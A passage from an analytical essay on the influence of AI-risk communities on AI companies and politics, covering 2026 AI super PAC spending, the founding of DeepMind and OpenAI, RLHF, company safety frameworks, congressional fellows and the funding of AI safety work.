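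Bores probably did not lose because of Leading the Future's money. Lasher had the support of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, and of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind him. The LessWrong post reports estimates of Bores's chances that rose from 20% in October, before the attacks began, to 30% by April, mostly through several small revisions. According to the post, the attacks helped Bores by bringing him favourable news coverage. The post came from a supporter, who may have been too optimistic, but prediction markets also put Bores's chances at about 30%.

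Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its named target, but Lasher, who won the congressional nomination, had also campaigned on AI safety. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told both companies that he would not take his cues from either.

But the network may have cared more about deterring other politicians than about this seat. The LessWrong post argued that the network aimed to make an example of Bores, an underdog whose likely defeat it could take credit for. Bores said the same in his concession speech. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. The LessWrong post cited the writer's friends in Washington, who said this strategy was working. If they were right, its main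 effect would be bills that legislators never introduced, which are much harder to count than votes.

### The November results

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it for or against Bores in the Manhattan race. Both spent much less after the primaries. By the end of October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general election. Stan reports that most of Leading the Future's roughly $10 million for the general election went to safe seats.

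*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million of spending by all AI super PACs across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The next table shows seven of the more informative contests. Most of its general-election figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Contest | Main AI spending | Result |
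|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| San Francisco's House seat | Public First Action: over $3 million for Wiener | Wiener won |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants regulation: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
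| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all four of whom lost.

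The parties' overall performance explains most of these results, which look terrible for Leading the Future and fairly good for Public First. *AI and Crypto’s Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) points out that Democrats won both houses of Congress. Democrats also won all four of the table's contests between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network had paid for the advertising. The Republicans supported by Public First in Alabama and Leading the Future in South Carolina both lost.

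Voters may also have had opinions about AI that neither network had shaped. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. But a polling firm that Rogelberg cites found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, so it probably decided few congressional elections.

Wiener's victory is the communities' best result, because the swing to the Democrats cannot explain it. His opponent, Connie Chan, was also on the left and had Pelosi's endorsement, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). The race was tight, so more than $3 million could have made a difference. But Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost a decade, and voters knew him for his work on housing and gay rights as well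 as AI, so he might have won without the money.

Wiener now wants a strong federal regulator and a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. The shutdown requirement was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. He told MIT Technology Review that he had hoped Congress would act before the end of the year but no longer expected it to, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

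Either network could still publish an impressive list of winners, but a win rate that includes safe seats largely reflects how well a network can predict results. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, told a newsletter that it had picked the winner about 92% of the time in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Across crypto and AI groups together, White found that 61% of the contests they entered were safe for their side, and that these contests received only 18% of the money.

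Altman seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million, and slow progress in Congress partly suits the group because there are no strict federal rules. Congress also hasn't passed the national law the group wants, so California's and New York's laws remain in force.

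### Comparing the disputes

| Dispute | What the communities' side wanted | Whose decision settled it | Outcome for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A different chief executive | Employees and Microsoft | Loss, with small concessions |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Legal duties to prevent catastrophes | California's governor | Loss |
| SB 53, 2025 | As many of those duties as could pass | Legislature and governor | Partial win |
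| Bores, 2026 | A champion of AI safety in Congress | Manhattan Democrats | Loss, to someone with a similar policy |
| Wiener, 2026 | The same | San Francisco voters | Win |

The communities' side did worst inside a company, where it had formal authority but not the staff, money or computing power that the company needed. It did better in politics, where company leaders also need other people's votes, but even there it never beat a united industry. Anthropic, a leading AI company, endorsed SB 53 and was a large donor to the group that backed Wiener, so in both cases one cannot separate the communities' influence from Anthropic's.

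The communities were divided over OpenAI, where safety researchers signed the letter against the board. Most of them wanted SB 1047 to pass, but they disagreed about Anthropic's amendments. In the elections, the split was between people who want safeguards while development continues and people who want development to stop. A reader of the LessWrong post quoted Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, who accused the established AI safety groups of being comfortable with AI development and of spending "a lot of dollars" against politicians who want a pause. If Shakir is right, some of that money was spent against politicians whose position on AI is close to Yudkowsky's, and the result of such a race can't be counted as a win or a loss for the communities as a whole.

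This record gives little support to the claim that AI-risk communities control the industry. Dahl's third condition was that a group regularly gets its way, and on this record the communities do not. The record also doesn't support the claim that they have no influence, because company leaders would hardly have raised more than $100 million to resist the laws these communities promote if they had nothing to fear from them. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't tried to advance those laws.

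### Why visible disputes are a biased sample

Most disagreements inside a company never become public, because one side gives way early. Suppose a safety team asks for 50 changes in a year. Managers accept 45 and reject five, and one of the rejections leads to a resignation that newspapers report. Anyone relying on the news would see only a dispute that the safety team lost, and would miss the 45 requests that managers accepted.

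The opposite bias is also possible if the team had already learned not to ask for the changes it most wanted. Outsiders rarely know what a team decided not to request, so they cannot tell which bias is larger.

The three disputes are also unusual because they concern who should run a company, what the law should require and who should sit in Congress. Compromise on these questions is difficult, and both sides are willing to spend a lot on them. Smaller decisions, such as how long to test a model or which research to fund, are more common and may be easier to influence. Journalists are also far more likely to cover a conflict between famous people than a meeting where everyone agreed.

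The losing side in a dispute can still have influence. Parts of SB 1047 became law in SB 53, and Lasher promised to work for the kind of regulation that Bores was known for. Politicians often adopt a defeated rival's popular ideas.

The claim that the communities had influence cannot be disproved if every win counts as proof of it and every loss as a hidden form of it. Dahl made the same objection to theories of a hidden elite. The claim therefore needs separate evidence in each case. There is some for SB 53, because one can compare the two bills line by line and trace the report that connects them. There is less for Lasher, who might have favoured AI regulation even if Bores had not run. There is almost none for OpenAI, since nobody has shown that the company became more cautious because its directors once dismissed Altman.

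## What influence runs between the communities and the companies without control?

An introduction to an investor, a persuasive essay or a job offer can change what a company does without anyone winning a dispute. In ways like these, people in the AI-risk communities helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started, developed training methods that made chatbots useful, and worked out the first safety policies of the kind leading AI companies now publish. Some of these effects were close to the opposite of what the communities wanted. The industry has also influenced the communities, because fortunes made in technology pay for much of their work and AI companies employ many of their members.

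### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first big investor, at the Singularity Summit. According to Business Insider, Demis Hassabis had prepared for a year and talked to him about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

Hassabis would probably have found money elsewhere, but perhaps not soon, because few investors took AGI seriously in 2010. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*. If DeepMind was mainstream by then, other investors were available, and the introduction saved the company a few years at most.

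The people who made the introduction had little say in DeepMind's later sale. Elon Musk tried to buy the company and Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis chose Google in 2014, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the "Singularity crowd", though he shared its assumption that a single careful project would be the safest way to build very powerful AI.

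In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for people building AI and people worried about it. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, names Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever among the builders, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk among the worried. The two groups had mostly not talked before, and each tended to think the other crazy or reckless. Later, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, and then helped start OpenAI as a rival.

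It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have existed without the communities. Musk had read their arguments and feared what Google might do with AI. But Mallaby also describes him as bitter that DeepMind had rejected his offer to buy it, so he might have started a competitor even if he had never read those arguments.

### Why having an effect is not steering

In 2023, Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind and OpenAI get started and wrote that he had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman was needling a critic, and it suits the head of an AI company to say that the critics started the race. But some people sympathetic to the communities say something similar. The scientist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the field. Yudkowsky regards the launch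 of OpenAI as a disaster.

Anyone who warns that AI could become the most powerful technology in history also tells ambitious readers that whoever builds it first will be very powerful. Those readers can believe the claim about AI's power and still ignore the advice that comes with it.

Steering something means moving it in a direction you have chosen and correcting it when it drifts. Suppose Nadia publishes a warning that a certain training method would make AI systems good at deceiving people, and an insurance company reads it and adopts the method to increase sales. She has greatly affected the company without steering it. If Altman is right about Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's case is similar, since he wanted people to learn how to control superintelligence before anyone built it.

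People can also use Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier to defend the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. Without them, a bank or an advertising company might have built AGI with no safety researchers. This could be true even if the warnings brought powerful AI forward by several years. But the people who make the argument often work for the companies they are defending.

### Safety researchers inside the companies

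Many community members have tried to influence AI companies by joining them. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that the main result was faster progress.

The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others published an influential version in 2017. Christiano and Leike saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. It also proved very useful for making products. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

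ChatGPT has a similar history. In 2021 OpenAI researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Several joined the project because they hoped that a model with access to sources would be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Christiano disputes how much RLHF mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. The essay cites the comparison with GPT-3 as evidence against him. That comparison shows that RLHF was valuable, but not that the companies needed safety researchers to discover it, since they had an obvious commercial reason to want models that follow instructions.

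The researchers often said that someone else would do the work if they did not. *What just happened?* points out that this other person was frequently another safety researcher. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis had expected that approach to be too simple to work. At both companies, people who feared AI helped remove obstacles that might have slowed it.

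Another common justification was the "overhang" argument. If developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, somebody may later use all the spare chips at once and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Building bigger models early would therefore make progress more gradual. But early progress also attracts money and talent, which make later progress faster. Altman used the argument too, and then tried to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of chips.

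Safety staff did achieve some of what they intended, by the essay's account. It credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT came out, and its writer admires some of the company's research on how models work internally. He also says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He complains that people who kept producing the opposite of their stated aims went on trusting their own judgement.

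### How safety frameworks spread

Company safety frameworks are probably the communities' most visible influence on the industry. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and which protections it will add if it finds them. Researchers at Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, helped develop the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The nonprofit's testing team later became METR, which now studies the frameworks.

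OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that all three companies had detailed policies before sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write them. Four more developers later joined the promise, and a later edition counted twelve companies with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu.

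Some of this would have happened without the communities. Governments were worried about AI after ChatGPT, and Britain asked the leading companies to describe their policies before its summit in November 2023. Companies such as Nvidia and Naver, which have few known links with rationalists or effective altruists, published theirs only after governments became involved.

The content of the frameworks is better evidence of influence than their number. All three early frameworks address the possibility that a model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could act dangerously on its own. These risks were the communities' priorities. A company that had started from the concerns of its ordinary customers, or of researchers who study discrimination, would probably have written a different framework.

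In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts among the policy's successes that it prompted OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks and that the idea then entered laws in California and New York. He gives the policy much less credit for firmness. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version tied each level of ability to protections meant to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause if those protections fell short. Semafor reported that, shortly before that change, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

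The communities had a large influence on what companies write down and test, but much less on whether they pause development. Testing takes some money and a few weeks, while a company that pauses could lose its place in the market.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had helped set up. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared rules, such as licences for powerful models, that the leading companies could afford more easily than small rivals could.

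Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work or require them to hold any view on AI. Its defenders added that Congress has few technical experts and that outside groups have paid for scientific fellows there for decades. Two months later, Politico found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Lawmakers who distrusted advice from one group of fellows could easily end up relying on the other group.

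A fellow who drafts questions for a hearing or explains a bill to a senator has influence, but the senator decides. A researcher could measure that influence by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one. Nobody seems to have done this. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on advanced AI, so if the aim was to pass one, the fellows have not succeeded.

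The evidence is stronger for the executive branch. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models. RAND, a research organisation, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and its head at the time, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of Anthropic. But Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the people who had helped write it could not stop him.

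### The field as a community of knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), writing in the journal *First Monday*, tried to explain how such a small field came to reach so many institutions. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Their study is a description based on the field's practices and writings, and it follows four of them:

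- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advice attract newcomers and point them towards jobs in AI safety.
- **Forecasting.** Estimates of when AGI will arrive, or how likely a disaster is, turn a vague worry into numbers that policymakers can discuss.
- **Research papers.** These turn the community's fears into technical problems that machine learning researchers can work on.
- **Prize competitions.** Cash prizes draw outsiders to the questions that funders think important. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on AI risk.

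The four reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and realises that the same community is shaping how companies and governments think about AI. Because members spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, the community is still heard in debates about AI even when outsiders criticise it.

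This account of how ideas spread is convincing and fits the recruitment figures. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But the study behind this account cannot show how much any of the four practices changed what a company did. It deliberately leaves out other groups worried about AI, so it has no comparison. People who study discrimination by algorithms also have conferences, papers and prizes, and comparing the two fields might show whether the safety field's influence came from its methods or its money. UC Santa Cruz's (2025) announcement of a talk by Ahmed mentions a follow-up interview study, which could reveal more about why members made their choices.

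The forums also have a drawback. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers also cite speed as a reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

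### The distance between safety and ethics research

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures one side of this insularity. In it, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms used in safety research and 102 used in ethics research, such as work on fairness and accountability, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both lists.

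They then looked at who wrote papers together among people with more than one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only about half would have if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. For every collaboration between the fields, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics.

The separation is real, but some of the paper's other findings show less than they seem to. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They treat the concentration as a sign that a few people connect the two fields, but most of it comes from the way scientific networks are built, in which a few people write papers with a great many others. And about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from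 both fields.

The study also leaves out forums, company reports and unpublished papers, where a lot of safety research appears. Many of the "safety" authors it includes work on topics such as the robustness of image recognition and may never have heard of LessWrong. The 83.1% figure therefore describes two research fields, and the gap between ethics researchers and people in the AI-risk communities could be wider or narrower.

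Ethics researchers are among the sharpest critics of both AI companies and effective altruism. If safety researchers seldom work with them, a company or government that consults safety researchers will hear fewer of those criticisms, and the safety researchers may too.

*First Monday* published Ahmed's study in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors were more worried about influence in the other direction. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own journals.

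### Who pays for AI safety

A few fortunes made in technology have paid for most of the field's growth.

| Donor | Source of the money | Tie to AI companies | Scale of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Facebook | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic | More than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later investments | Invested in DeepMind and Anthropic | Many grants to safety groups; no complete public total |
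| FTX | Cryptocurrency exchange | Owned part of Anthropic until 2024 | Roughly $32 million for AI safety in 2022 |
| Vitalik Buterin | The cryptocurrency Ethereum | No known large stake | About $665 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021 |
| Anthropic's founders | Anthropic shares | They run the company | Pledged 80% of their shares, for unspecified causes |

The figure for Moskovitz and Tuna comes from Transformer and covers Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Transformer, which reports on this dependence, says Coefficient is its own main funder. Coefficient and a few similar donors also pay for much of the training for new researchers, including MATS.

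The collapse of FTX showed how exposed the field was to the failure of a donor. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given money to dozens of organisations in a few months. In November 2022 the funding stopped, and the bankruptcy lawyers asked some recipients to return what they had received.

Concentrated funding can shape research without any donor giving an order. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, "misguided". He blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Others think the work is among the most promising in the field, and students might have chosen it without any encouragement. But young researchers who know which work a few funders prefer have a strong reason to favour it.

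The founders of Anthropic could soon have far more to give than any other donor. At the offering price of $83, 80% of their shares would be worth about $112 billion, more than 500 times what Coefficient gave in the period above. They may spend it on other causes, such as malaria or museums, and they may take decades. But if even 1% went to AI safety, many organisations that are supposed to judge Anthropic would depend on money from people whose wealth rises and falls with its share price.

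### Does the money soften criticism?

Critics say that people in AI-risk communities go easy on companies that pay them, might hire them or employ their friends. A drug company that funds the institute testing its medicines creates the same problem, even if the medicines work and the scientists are honest, because the institute would risk losing that funding if it reported that a medicine didn't work.

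The best evidence comes from people's accounts of their own behaviour. *What just happened?* describes how its author reread an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against the post. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, which he later joined partly for the prestige. He could also find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years Christiano worked there.

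Companies can also limit criticism directly. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of lawyers and communications staff who checked research for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects, an example of what Bachrach and Baratz called "nondecisions". In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements.

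Kokotajlo went on to lead the team that wrote *AI 2027*, so his case is evidence for the reply as well as the charge. Donors and employees quite often oppose the companies they have ties to:

- Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.
- Yudkowsky's institute took more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and now campaigns for a worldwide halt.
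- The Center for AI Safety, another past recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, organised the statement against Anthropic in November 2026.
- Some employees of AI companies supported SB 1047 when most of their employers opposed it.

These examples show that money does not always buy silence. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't soften criticism in general, because examples of critics leave out the people who kept quiet. Several of the critics also had some protection from financial pressure. Yudkowsky's institute received its largest grants before it began campaigning for a halt, and Buterin's gift gives the Future of Life Institute an income that no AI company can threaten.

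Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies and spending the profits on safety, though he accepts that criticism of this approach is fair. He argues that well-known founders can raise money without him, and that he will have more to give away if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. Wei Dai, a computer scientist long respected on LessWrong who also feared AI, gave up a fortune by turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to seem to approve of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it.

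Jobs may matter more than grants, because so many people hope to be hired. Transformer reports that a typical doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of what OpenAI's technical staff do. People also move easily between the companies and the organisations that fund or check them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Holden Karnofsky. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Such moves bring useful knowledge to both sides, and most of the people Transformer interviewed thought that colleagues generally handled the conflicts of interest in good faith. But people who might apply to Anthropic have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

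This pressure is difficult to separate from honest agreement. People who think that careful companies should be at the frontier are more likely to join one, so Anthropic's employees would defend it even if their salaries had no effect on them. One employee has said that before he started, he wrote down the events that would make him resign, and that he does not count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay. Other LessWrong users asked him what could count as breaking Anthropic's safety policy if dropping the pause commitment did not. A better test would compare what the same people wrote about a company before and after they took its money, and would include a similar group who never took any. Somebody could do this, since so many of these people have posted on public forums for fifteen years.

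### Where governments have reduced the dependence

Until about 2023, a safety researcher who did not want to work for a company usually needed a grant from one of a few donors. Governments now offer another source of funding, most of all in Britain. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests models and funds outside research. Another British agency, ARIA, committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety, and Canada set aside C$50 million for its own institute.

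American researchers have gained less. Transformer found that federal agencies had little interest in research on making AI systems pursue the right goals. The National Science Foundation did start a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, but Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money.

Public money also has limits. The British institute relies on companies to let it test their models before release, and ministers can change its priorities, as they did in 2025 when they replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Governments recruit from the same small circle too. Christiano, for example, became head of safety at the American institute. A researcher who wants to measure whether a model can help make a virus can now apply to a government for money, but governments rarely fund campaigns, so a group that wants to stop companies from training such models still needs a rich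 donor or many small ones.
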